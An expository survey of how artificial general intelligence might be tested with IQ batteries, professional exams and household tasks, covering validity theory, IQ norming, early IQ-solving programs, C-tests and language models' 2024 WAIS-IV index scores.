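# Testing for artificial general intelligence with intelligence tests, professional exams and household tasks

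## What a test of general intelligence has to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth and level of ability of a capable human. There is no agreed way to tell whether a system has reached it. One old proposal is to give the machine a task that requires intelligence when a person does it, and see whether the machine succeeds. Three kinds of task come up repeatedly: IQ tests such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), professional licensing exams such as the bar exam for American lawyers, and household jobs such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

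Examiners can conclude more from a pass when the candidate is a person than when it is a machine. Someone who passes the bar exam can almost certainly also hold a conversation, remember it the next day, read a bus timetable and notice that a client is upset. The exam covers very little of this, but examiners can reasonably assume it because these abilities usually come together in people. A machine may pass the same exam with a very different set of other abilities, so those need separate evidence.

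### What people mean by AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can take over essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many such definitions and cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to set the threshold at systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

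When testing for AGI, it helps to separate breadth from level of skill. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that sets out "levels of AGI", gives each its own scale. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a set standard. Performance is how well it does on a task compared with people, and it runs from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "expert" (90th) and "exceptional" (99th) to "superhuman". AlphaFold, which only predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. The chatbots of September 2023 could attempt almost any written task but did most of them at the emerging level. AGI as people usually understand it requires both breadth and skill, and Morris and colleagues think "competent" performance across most mental tasks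 comes closest to that meaning.

Their breadth scale has only two values, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels of generality instead. The objection seems right. A system that is good at law, medicine and programming but hopeless with pictures is neither narrow nor general in any useful sense, and a tester needs some way to record that.

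"Human level" also needs a reference group. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult, and Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The choice of group can reverse a result. A program that writes passable French outperforms nearly every adult in Ohio, because most of them know no French, but it may still be below average among people who write French for a living.

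Most recent definitions of AGI do not require physical skill. Morris and colleagues hold that it adds to a system's generality but is not a requirement. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". OpenAI's definition is harder to meet without physical skill if economically valuable work includes trades such as plumbing. The coffee test, which requires a robot to brew coffee in any kitchen, therefore tests an ability that the first two definitions do not require, and a language model that fails it for lack of a body might still count as AGI under both.

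Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined how such differences affect a verdict. He took the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels of capability, psychological test profiles or the efficiency of learning new skills did not, and the economic definitions could not settle it without data on machines replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so the details are open to dispute. Whatever the details, two people can agree on everything a system has done and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

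### Why people looked beyond the Turing test

The best-known test of machine intelligence is the one Alan Turing described in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Researchers came to dislike the test because it rewards deception, which has little to do with intelligence, and because it covers only language. Its result also depends on the judge's skill, and a pass or fail doesn't measure progress. Morris and colleagues add that in practice the test has often shown how easy people are to fool.

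By 2016 researchers had organised a search for replacements for the Turing test. *Beyond the Turing Test*, by Marcus, Rossi and Veloso, introduced a special issue of *AI Magazine* devoted to them. The three had first looked for one successor, but Marcus recalled in Scientific American that they soon turned to several tests, reasoning that no single test measures athletic prowess either. Nautilus' *Goodbye Turing Test, Bring on the Turing Decathlon* described some of the candidates, including elementary-school exam questions and an "IKEA challenge", in which a robot reads the assembly instructions and holds each piece of furniture in place while a human partner turns the screw.

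IQ batteries avoid the limitation of a pass-or-fail result by giving a graded score. An examiner gives one person a range of short tasks that test several abilities, from explaining words to arranging blocks, and uses fixed rules to convert the results into a score that compares the person with others of the same age. Psychologists have about a century of evidence on how these scores relate to later life. A machine that matched the average adult on every part would have shown more than the ability to chat, but all of that evidence comes from people.

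Exams, by contrast, are attractive because they already exist and people already rely on them. In *My Computer Is an Honor Student*, Clark and Etzioni (2016) argued that standardized tests should be a key component, though not the whole, of a future battery of tests for AI, because the questions vary widely and require common sense and knowledge of the world as well as book learning. A state lets people practise law or medicine partly because they have passed a licensing exam, so a machine's pass looks like evidence that it could do professional work.

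Household tasks test abilities that the Turing test leaves out because it is confined to language. In the coffee test, proposed by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot enters a home it has never seen, finds the coffee machine, the coffee, the water and a mug, and makes a cup. The robot has to see, plan, handle fragile things and keep searching if the mugs are not in the first cupboard, and fluent language does not help it do this. Gary Marcus later suggested a harder test, working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, alongside four tasks that need no body, such as understanding a novel.

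### What conclusion a pass supports

The central question here is what psychologists call validity, the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a test score. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a rulebook published jointly by the American Educational Research Association and other professional bodies, treats "the validity of the test" as an incorrect phrase, because the same score can support one conclusion but not another. For example, a mathematics test may be good for placing pupils in the right course but not for judging their teachers.

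Some theorists locate validity in the instrument. On this view, a thermometer is valid because temperature causes its reading. Others locate it in the conclusions drawn from a measurement. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, regard the two views as compatible but build on the second, which is more useful for deciding what to believe about a machine. They write the argument as M ∧ A → I, where M is the measurement, A is a set of extra assumptions, and I is the conclusion. The measurement alone almost never yields the conclusion, so the main task is to justify the assumptions.

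The evidence a tester needs depends on how much the tester wants to conclude. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. One might conclude that the system will also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. This is a prediction about other tasks, and in principle the tester can check it simply by giving the system those questions and counting the right answers. A Stronger conclusion is that the system has expert-level mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe mathematical reasoning directly, so this claim needs more support. Scores should correlate strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability and less with scores on tests of different abilities, and the problems should cover all the important kinds of mathematics. The strongest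 conclusion is that the system has general intelligence. For that, the tester would need evidence about language, memory, perception, learning and everything else in the definition of general intelligence, and olympiad problems have no bearing on most of these.

People arguing about AI make all three claims, often in the same paragraph, and they commonly offer evidence for a prediction as if it were evidence for general intelligence. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief based on work by Salaudeen and colleagues, reduces the remedy to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

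*What is the right way of assessing AI?*, an essay from the educational assessment company No More Marking, takes the stricter view that language models' exam passes are close to meaningless until researchers know how the models achieve them. It notes that exam boards disqualify a person who saw the paper the night before, whatever the score. This view is too strict, because if a model's exam results reliably predicted the quality of its work for clients, an employer could use them without knowing how the model produced them. But somebody has to collect the evidence for that link, and for most exams it exists only for human candidates, if at all. The essay suggests letting the system do the job for a probationary period of a few months and looking at the work.

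In machine learning, the equivalent of seeing an exam paper early is called contamination, which means that a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them.

A test score can support one conclusion about a program without supporting a closely related one. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers tested image-recognition programs for years, is a clear example. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original method and ran the old programs on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that accuracy dropped by about 11 to 14 percent, yet the ranking of the programs stayed the same. Researchers could therefore conclude from ImageNet scores that one program was better than another, but not what percentage of images a program would recognise correctly, even for pictures gathered in nearly the same way.

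### Tests that are too narrow or too dated

Much confusion about AGI tests comes from mixing up two conditions. The first is that general intelligence is necessary to pass the test. Computer scientists informally call a problem "AI-complete" when they believe that solving it requires general intelligence. Passing such a test would show that a system has general intelligence, but a system that has it might still fail for other reasons. The second condition is that general intelligence is sufficient to pass. Failing a test that meets this condition shows that a system lacks general intelligence, but a system might pass without having it.

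The bar exam meets neither condition. Many intelligent people would fail it because they have never studied law, and a program might pass it on legal knowledge and reading skill alone. The coffee test also fails the second condition, since a generally intelligent person or machine without working hands could not pass it. A large set of tasks that nearly all adults can do comes close to meeting that condition. Morris and colleagues therefore find it much easier to show that a system is not AGI, which takes only one ordinary task it cannot do, than to show that it is. To conclude that a system is AGI, they would want it to pass a broad and growing set of tasks, including new ones that testers add while trying to make it fail. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100 percent, since people's abilities are also uneven.

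Most real tests meet neither condition perfectly but still provide some information. A pass multiplies the odds before the test that a system is general by the share of general systems that would pass, divided by the share of non-general systems that would pass. In a hypothetical case, if 90 percent of general systems and 5 percent of non-general systems would pass, a pass multiplies the odds by 18. If engineers then spend ten years building better specialised systems, until 80 percent of non-general systems would pass the same test, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

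The two standard complaints about AGI tests are that they are too narrow and that they are too dated. A test is too narrow if a system without general ability can pass it, or if it leaves out major parts of intelligence. It is too dated if it once separated stronger from weaker systems, or general from specialised ones, but no longer does.

A test can be too narrow, out of date, or both. Matches between chess engines are narrow but current. An engine such as Stockfish can only play chess, but the matches still show which of two engines is stronger. The Turing test is broad, because the judge may ask about anything, but it is dated. For decades a patient judge could expose the machine. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges talked for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, and picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. MNIST,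 a collection of handwritten digits for programs to recognise, is both narrow and dated. Researchers once used it to test new methods, but the best programs now get about 99.87 percent right, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka. When scores bunch at the top like this, which is called a ceiling effect, the remaining differences are too small to rank the programs.

### How an IQ score works

An IQ shows how a person's test score compares with other people's. The raw score is only a count of points, which has no meaning without that comparison. Test publishers therefore first give the test to a large reference group, whose score distribution becomes the test's norms.

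The conversion takes two steps. Subtract the group's average from the raw score and divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The result, usually written z, is the number of standard deviations above or below average. Then put it on the familiar scale:

IQ = 100 + 15 × z

Suppose people in their early thirties average 40 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 8. A candidate of that age who scores 56 is two standard deviations above average (z = 2), which corresponds to an IQ of 130. On a bell-shaped distribution, that is roughly the 98th percentile, and about one person in 44 scores higher. If people in their late seventies average 32 points with the same standard deviation, a score of 56 would give one of them z = 3 and an IQ of 145. A machine has no age, so anyone who reports its IQ has had to choose which age group to compare it with.

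Very high IQ scores rest on little evidence, even for people. The American norms for the fourth edition of the WAIS come from 2,200 people, split into age bands of 200 at most. In a band of 200, four or five people would be expected to score above 130. The highest overall score the test allows is 160, which corresponds to about one person in 32,000. A sample of 2,200 is too small to measure that rate, so percentiles at the extremes come from the assumed shape of the score distribution.

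The WAIS is a battery of tests that a trained examiner gives to one person at a time, usually taking more than an hour. The fourth edition, WAIS-IV, appeared in 2008, and its overall score draws on ten subtests in four groups called indices.

| Index | What it covers | A typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | Word knowledge, general knowledge, reasoning with words | Explain in what way two things, such as a boat and a bicycle, are alike |
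| Perceptual reasoning | Reasoning with shapes and patterns | Arrange red and white blocks to copy a printed design |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating information for a few seconds | Listen to a string of digits and repeat it backwards |
| Processing speed | Fast, accurate work on simple material | Copy the symbols that go with a row of digits, against the clock |

Each subtest has its own norms, which set the average score for the person's age at 10 and the standard deviation at 3. The examiner adds these scaled scores within each index and across the whole battery, then looks up the index scores and overall IQ in the publisher's tables. The current edition, the WAIS-5 (2024), splits perceptual reasoning into visual-spatial ability and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), making five indices.

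One reason to combine such different tasks into a single score is that people's results on them correlate. People who know more words than average also tend to copy block patterns faster and repeat longer strings of digits, and results on almost any pair of mental tests are related in a similar way. Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, described this pattern in 1904 and summarised it with a single statistical factor, the general factor or g.

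In the simplest model, a person's standardized score on a test is their level of g, the general factor, multiplied by the test's loading, plus a part specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.42. In typical batteries, g accounts for about 40 to 50 percent of the variation among people. Some psychologists think g reflects a single underlying capacity, and others think different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes. The correlations between tests are about as well established as anything in psychology, and they are why an hour of small tasks can support a conclusion about abilities the examiner never tested.

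Correlations between abilities are also the reason a total score is usually a fair summary of a person. A simplified battery might have four equally weighted indices, with each pair correlating at 0.5. A test-taker who scored 145 on two of them and 70 on the other two would have a total IQ of about 109, or the 74th percentile, which suggests a slightly bright adult. But half of the test-taker's abilities would be in the top fraction of a percent, and the other half in the bottom 2 or 3 percent. A psychologist who saw this profile in a person would disregard the total and ask about injury or illness. When researchers gave parts of the WAIS-IV to language models, they found profiles about as uneven as this one.

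## The proposal that machines should take IQ tests, and the small program that passed them

Programmers were giving machines questions from intelligence tests decades before language models existed. In the early 1960s Thomas Evans, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote ANALOGY, a program for picture puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to which of these five?" The program described each picture as shapes and the relations between them, such as "inside" or "above". It then looked for a rule that turned A into B and picked the answer that could be made from C by the most similar rule. *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues, 2015) reports that Evans compared the program's results with those of school pupils. Depending on the version, ANALOGY scored between slightly below the median ninth-grader and slightly above the median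 twelfth-grader.

Evans mainly wanted to understand analogy. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, saw another use for intelligence tests. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), he complained that psychologists were running excellent small experiments but never putting the results together. One of his remedies was to build a single program that would perform many different experimental tasks or, in another version of the idea, take a whole intelligence test, such as the WAIS or the Stanford-Binet, an older IQ battery. The variety of the subtests made this attractive, because one program for all of them would need one theory of how the mind works. Newell also wanted the program to interpret the instructions for each task as well as carry it out. Most later programs did not meet this condition, because a programmer had read the instructions for them.

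### Psychometric AI

In 2003 Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, proposed that the whole field of AI make passing intelligence tests its goal. They called this Psychometric AI, after psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental traits. Their first definition counted a machine or a person as intelligent if and only if it did extremely well on every validated intelligence test. They then widened the definition, and *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (Bringsjord, 2011) kept the wider version. It commits the field to building machines that perform at least solidly on "all established, validated tests of intelligence and mental ability", including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. In one creativity test, people list unusual uses for tin cans.

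Their own machine, PERI, was a robot arm with a camera and a two-finger gripper. They started it on block design, the WAIS subtest in which people copy a pattern with coloured blocks. The software recorded the colours on each side of the blocks. It divided the target picture into smaller and smaller pieces until each piece matched the side of some block, then assigned a block to each piece. PERI found the solution to any design in under a second, then built it with the gripper. In *Psychometric AI*, Schimanski (2006) then reported results on several problems from Picture Arrangement, a WAIS subtest in which people put jumbled pictures in an order that tells a story.

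Critics had already called IQ tests too narrow to settle whether a machine is intelligent. In 1987 Martin Fischler and Oscar Firschein objected that programmers would have to prepare a machine specially for each type of question, since nobody could explain a new task to it in conversation. Bringsjord answers that this is true of geometric analogies but not of the WAIS. In its Comprehension subtest, the examiner asks open questions about everyday life, such as why car tyres are made of rubber and not plastic. Some people thought the Turing test already covered all this. Bringsjord and Schimanski replied that nobody had made real progress towards passing it, whereas a battery of tests gives engineers separate goals, some of them within reach.

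They were less convincing in answering the objection that block design is too simple to support such large claims. They said that AI's pioneers had made large claims on slighter evidence, and that PERI was moving on to tests no program could yet do, though this second point was a promise about later work. In people, block design scores correlate with vocabulary, but PERI's colour-matching algorithm had no connection with vocabulary.

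### Detterman's challenge

In February 2011 IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* In response, Douglas Detterman, who edited the journal *Intelligence*, proposed in *A challenge to Watson* (2011) that experts on human intelligence construct a unique battery of tests for any computer and give it an actual IQ score.

The challenge had two levels. At the easier level, programmers could supply data and then add algorithms to organise it, so they could build a solver once they knew what types of question to expect. At the harder level, they had to supply all the algorithms before any data, and the machine had to organise the information itself, as people do. Detterman would call a machine truly intelligent only if it passed the harder level, and he doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

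### A program of 960 lines

Two researchers at Monash University in Australia had tried something close to the easier level eight years earlier. In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) described a program of about 960 lines, written in the language Perl. Pritika Sanghi was an undergraduate, and the program was a third-year project that took a quarter of a semester.

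The program was based on the idea that most IQ questions belong to a few types. A user typed a question into a web page, and the program searched the question for keywords. If it found "insert", "what" or "which" together with "number", "digit", "sequence" or "series", it treated the question as a series to continue. It then checked the series against a list of common patterns.

Take 7, 10, 13, 16. Each number is 3 more than the one before, so the next is 19. In 3, 6, 12, 24, each number is double the one before, so the next is 48. The series 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 fits neither pattern, since the differences are 2, 4, 8 and 16 and the ratios also change. It belongs to a mixed family in which each number is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a fixed amount:

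next = a × current + b

The first three numbers give two equations, 5 = 3a + b and 9 = 5a + b, so a = 2 and b = −1. The same rule turns 9 into 17 and 17 into 33, which confirms it, so the next number is 65. The list also contained squares, cubes, Fibonacci series (where each number is the sum of the two before it) and hybrids such as 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, which adds 2 to that sum each time. For a person, the hard part of such a question is thinking of the pattern, which the programmers had already done for the program.

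The program solved word puzzles by brute force alone. In "wi..nt", for example, the test-taker must find two letters that end the first word and begin the second. The program searched a list of 25,143 words for letters that fit, such as "re", which makes "wire" and "rent". But somebody first had to retype the puzzle as "2-wi-nt", and Sanghi and Dowe reformatted most of the test questions by hand.

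The program had no method for number matrices, codes, directions, comparisons such as "A is taller than B", odd-one-out questions or anything with pictures. For each such question with n possible answers, Sanghi and Dowe gave the program 1/n of a point, the average score from guessing. On a test of 50 questions with five options each, if the program solved 30 and had no method for the other 20, it would score 30 + 20 × 1/5 = 34.

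The program averaged an IQ of 96.3 on twelve tests and beat the human average of 100 on eight of them. The psychologist Hans Eysenck, who wrote popular books of IQ puzzles, created eight of the twelve tests, and the program averaged about 105.5 on those. It scored 108, 84, 60 and 59 on the other four, which came from websites. It did well on tests that concentrated on mathematics and patterns, and badly where general knowledge and language mattered more.

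These figures need some discounting because none of the tests was the WAIS, and Ohlsson and colleagues find it very unclear whether anyone had normed them carefully. A person had also done much of the reading for the program. The figures therefore don't show that the program had the IQ of an average adult. People commonly take the ability to answer such questions as a sign of intelligence, and the program answered many of them, but nobody involved thought it was intelligent.

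### The argument that IQ tests are not for machines

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, a colleague in Valencia, later used the program to answer Detterman in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012). They agreed with him that IQ tests measure machine intelligence better than chess or quiz shows do. However, they thought that programmers with Watson's budget could probably make the Perl program excel at a very wide range of IQ tests. They also thought the program's success had already shown that conventional tests do not work for machines.

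The first premise is that IQ tests assume a human taker. Psychologists designed them to find differences between people, so the tests leave out important abilities that almost everyone has, such as recognising a chair. A machine may lack these abilities even if it scores highly on the usual questions. The way examiners give the tests also causes problems. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, note that people continue a sequence in the "natural" way without feedback, whereas researchers who test animals use rewards instead of instructions. An unsuitable format can hide intelligence. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose limited ability to respond would have severely hindered him on conventional tests.

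A defender of IQ tests can reply that examiners should test the missing abilities as well. Psychologists already have special versions for young children and people with disabilities. Besold and colleagues ask who would decide which tests to include, and by what criteria. This is a real difficulty, but it is a reason to add to the human tests rather than discard them. A face-to-face WAIS also requires many more abilities than a typed quiz. The test-taker has to follow spoken instructions, look at pictures and move blocks, so the Perl program could not have started it.

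Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also argue that machines have no reference population. Psychologists usually work out how hard a question is from the share of people who get it wrong. But programmers can make a machine behave however they like, even failing the easy questions and answering the hard ones, so "the mere notion of an 'average' machine is ridiculous". The general factor g has the same problem, since it summarises correlations across a population. A tester can't solve this by using the figures for humans and relying on the questions most closely tied to g, because these include number series, which the Perl program was good at.

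The best answer to this is that comparing a machine with people requires only a human population. Human norms are the right ones for judging whether a machine does as well as an average adult, and AGI is defined by comparison with people. The premise weakens conclusions about untested abilities more, because those conclusions rest on correlations among people. A tester could still report that a machine solved as many block designs as the average 30-year-old, but would have to test its vocabulary separately.

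The last premise is about what testers would do once machines began to pass. They could look for questions that people can answer and machines cannot. Websites do this with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors type in to show they are human. Reading distorted letters takes hardly any thought, so a CAPTCHA distinguishes people from programs without measuring intelligence. Each time programmers learn to beat one version, somebody has to create another. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expected a battery of "machine-unfriendly" IQ questions to need replacing in the same way.

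But Detterman could have chosen a wide range of human abilities in advance, kept the questions secret and given every machine the same battery, instead of picking questions because machines failed them. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concede that his colleagues could easily devise a diverse battery that the average person would pass and the Perl program would fail. They also point out that the program had passed tests it had not seen before, but those tests used familiar types of question, such as number series, and the program had no way of coping with a new type.

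Besold and colleagues add a reason to keep even the types of question secret. Practice raises people's scores on intelligence tests only to a limited extent, but a programmer can build a system that does nothing except score well on them. The 2012 argument therefore holds against published puzzles and familiar formats, but is much weaker against a broad battery of tests that programmers have not seen.

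### ConceptNet takes a children's test

Ohlsson and colleagues gave a program the verbal part of a commercial IQ test, the Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence. The test is a relative of the WAIS for young children, and its American publisher had normed it on about 1,700 of them. The program combined ConceptNet 4, an MIT database of everyday facts contributed by web users, with software for drawing conclusions from those facts. A typical fact links two concepts by a relation, as in "a fawn is a deer".

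The researchers wrote fewer than 500 lines of code to turn the test questions into queries. For "Why do we put on sunscreen in summer?", one of their own practice questions, the code removed "why", reduced the rest to the concepts "put sunscreen" and "summer", and looked up the most strongly associated fact that could serve as a reason. It returned that sunscreen is used for "box". It did better on "Why do we shower?", returning "become clean".

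The same answers gave ConceptNet a verbal IQ of 100 under the norms for four-year-olds, 88 under those for five-year-olds and 72 under those for seven-year-olds. The score also depended on the choice of subtests, because an examiner calculates it from three of five and has some freedom in choosing them. Judged as a four-year-old, ConceptNet reached the 79th percentile on its three best subtests, the 50th on the standard three and the 21st on its three worst. On individual subtests, where 10 is average for the child's age, it scored 13 on both vocabulary and finding similarities, 10 on general information, and 7 on both comprehension and guessing a word from clues.

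Some of its mistakes were unlike any a child would make. Given three practice clues to the word "lion", including that it is a big yellowish-brown cat, the program offered "dog", "farm", "creature", "home" and "cat", in that order. Ohlsson and colleagues say the result does not mean ConceptNet has the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. They recommend the test for comparing AI systems and finding their weak points. The program scored lowest on guessing words from clues and on comprehension, the subtest most closely tied to common sense. The overall score of 100 concealed this weakness, but the subtests of a broad, carefully normed test revealed it, where number series alone would have missed it.

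### The "big switch"

ConceptNet needed different code for each subtest. During practice it answered "blue" to almost every question about colour, which was right for the sky but wrong for snow, so the researchers wrote a special routine for colours. Each such addition is reasonable, but a programmer who keeps making them ends up with a collection of separate solvers.

In the review *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems* (2016, with a short version in 2017), Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues examined about thirty programs that had tackled intelligence test problems since Evans. Half had appeared since 2011. Very few could handle more than one kind of test, and many had parts of the solution built in. They want a test to contain many different problems, to prevent what they call the "big switch" approach, in which a small program recognises the type of problem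 and passes it to a solver written for that type. Variety makes this approach more laborious, but programmers who knew the hundred types of question on a test could still write a hundred solvers.

How a machine gets its answers matters because a test covers only a sample of the tasks that people can do. If one general ability produced the success on the sample, that success is good evidence about the other tasks. A collection of separate solvers, however, may have no solver for the next type of problem. If the switch had a good solver for every task that people can do, it would be as capable as a person, but passing a test doesn't show that it has them.

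Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend replacing fixed lists of questions with software that generates new ones, and combining existing types of problem into types that no programmer has prepared for. They would also vary the presentation and difficulty. They propose a public library of problems that would record how people and programs had done on each one. Testers would keep renewing it so that systems could not memorize the answers.

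### Difficulty without a population

Testers who generate new questions need to know how hard the questions are before anyone has tried them. Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had already proposed a way to do this in 1998. They built their C-test from letter sequences to continue, as in many IQ tests, but calculated the difficulty of each sequence from the programs that can generate it. Legg and Hutter wrote in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that they knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test.

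The measure of difficulty comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. For a sequence x, it is

Kt(x) = min over p of [length(p) + log₂ time(p)]

where p is any program that produces x, its length is in bits, and its time is the number of steps it takes to run. A sequence is easy if some short, fast program produces it. The logarithm comes from imagining a solver that knows nothing and tries out all possible programs, shortest first. To find a program of 10 bits that runs for 64 steps, it needs up to about 2¹⁰ × 64 = 65,536 steps. This is 2¹⁶, so the difficulty is 16. No human or machine population enters the calculation, which removes one of the main objections to IQ tests for machines.

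A sequence also needs a single reasonable continuation. Gizmag gives 2, 7, 1, 8 as a series that culture-free tests cannot use, because the answer, 2, is obvious only to someone who recognises the digits of the mathematical constant e. The C-test requires that all programs of nearly the shortest length continue the sequence in the same way. The sequence a, b, b, c, c fails because the next letter is c if the pattern is one a, two b's and three c's, but d if it is one a and then two of every other letter.

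*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) reports preliminary evidence that people's success on the test tracked the calculated difficulty and that their scores correlated with their IQ results.

Then the Perl program took the C-test and scored slightly better than people overall, solving even some of the difficult sequences. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo called this "a fatal torpedo" for their research plan. The mathematics was sound, but Levin's measure gives the difficulty for a solver that starts with no knowledge. The Perl program probably did well because it started with a list of common patterns, which let it skip most of the search.

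Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that a machine about which nothing is known needs a universal test, valid for people, animals, machines and groups of them at any level of intelligence. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) had proposed such a test, with interactive tasks in place of fixed sequences. This also dealt with a criticism, reported by Legg and Hutter, that the C-test is static and never requires the test-taker to act on anything. But randomly generating new and varied tasks was evidently not enough, because some simple algorithms scored better than people on them in early trials.

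In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) returns to the C-test and replaces its imaginary solver, which has no prior knowledge, with a small language model, which has a great deal of knowledge about the world. Sequences can now draw on that knowledge. For example, H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F gives the first letters of the symbols for the chemical elements. The difficulty of a sequence combines how improbable the model finds a hint with how many tokens, or pieces of text, it then needs to reach the answer, using the hint that gives the lowest total. If the model gives that hint a probability of one in 2²⁰ after seeing the sequence, and then needs 1,024 (2¹⁰) tokens, the difficulty is 20 + 10 = 30 bits. Common patterns have low difficulty because the model has already learned them.

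He generated 151 sequences, 51 of which passed all the checks with his main reference model, and gave them to twelve language models. Success fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The success rate of the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fell below one in three at about 190 bits, and the hardest sequence was at 380 bits. A model can therefore help set questions that are too hard for a much stronger one, which makes the new C-test less likely to become dated than a fixed IQ test. The C-test is still narrow, because every question is a sequence to continue. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a possible next step.

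## Language models on the Wechsler scale and other IQ tests

In the spring of 2023 Eka Roivainen, a clinical psychologist in Finland, typed questions from the third edition of the WAIS into ChatGPT. Only five of the eleven subtests, all verbal, could be given in writing. In his Scientific American article *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test*, he estimated its verbal IQ at 155, above 99.9 percent of the norm group. Its long answers helped because the scoring manual gives extra points for detail. Roivainen scored lower when he took the test at college, which he attributes mainly to his brief answers.

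ChatGPT could not take the subtests with pictures and blocks. But people with a high verbal IQ usually have a high full-scale IQ too, so Roivainen wrote that ChatGPT appeared very intelligent by human standards. He had doubts, since it also failed to name the father of Sebastian's children. A year later, researchers at Google and the University of Washington found that inferring full-scale IQ from verbal IQ, though reasonable for people, was badly wrong for language models.

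### Turning the WAIS into prompts

In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues gave subtests of the WAIS-IV to ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Six of the models could accept images as well as text.

For the spoken subtests, the researchers typed the examiner's instructions from the manual, then the practice example and the question. For the picture subtests, they attached the image and typed the instructions. Only the six models that accept images took these subtests. The models could not take block design, which requires arranging real cubes by hand. The WAIS-IV allows a substitute, Figure Weights, in which the test-taker sees a scale balanced with coloured shapes and works out which shapes would balance a second scale. Using it, the researchers could still calculate a perceptual reasoning index.

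The researchers found no faithful way to give the models the timed processing speed subtests. A full-scale IQ requires scores on all four indices, so none of the models has one.

The researchers cut the sentence that lets a person ask to hear an arithmetic problem again, because models often asked for the repeat instead of answering. They kept other phrases meant for a listener, such as "Listen". Some models then replied that they could not hear, or that they were listening, and the researchers gave them no further help.

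Two clinical psychologists trained on the WAIS-IV marked the answers and settled ambiguous ones together. They converted the totals into scores using the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

### The scores of 2024

These models are now old, and their scores are of historical interest. On each index, 100 is average for the age group, and scores run from 50 to 150.

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
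|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 145 | 145 | 81 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini Nano (Google) | 89 | 95 | no image input |

GPT-4o was above 99.7 percent of young adults in verbal comprehension and below 99.7 percent of them in perceptual reasoning. Anyone who wants a single figure might average its three indices:

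(141 + 150 + 58) / 3 ≈ 116

The publisher does not calculate an IQ this way. An IQ of 116 is at about the 86th percentile, but it describes none of GPT-4o's abilities, because the model's nearest index score is 25 points away and its furthest is 58.

According to the publisher's tables, about 0.2 percent of the norm group had a gap between verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning as large as GPT-4o's 83 points. The tables give the same figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 64-point gap, presumably because they don't distinguish between gaps above some smaller size, so the real figure for 83 points may be far lower.

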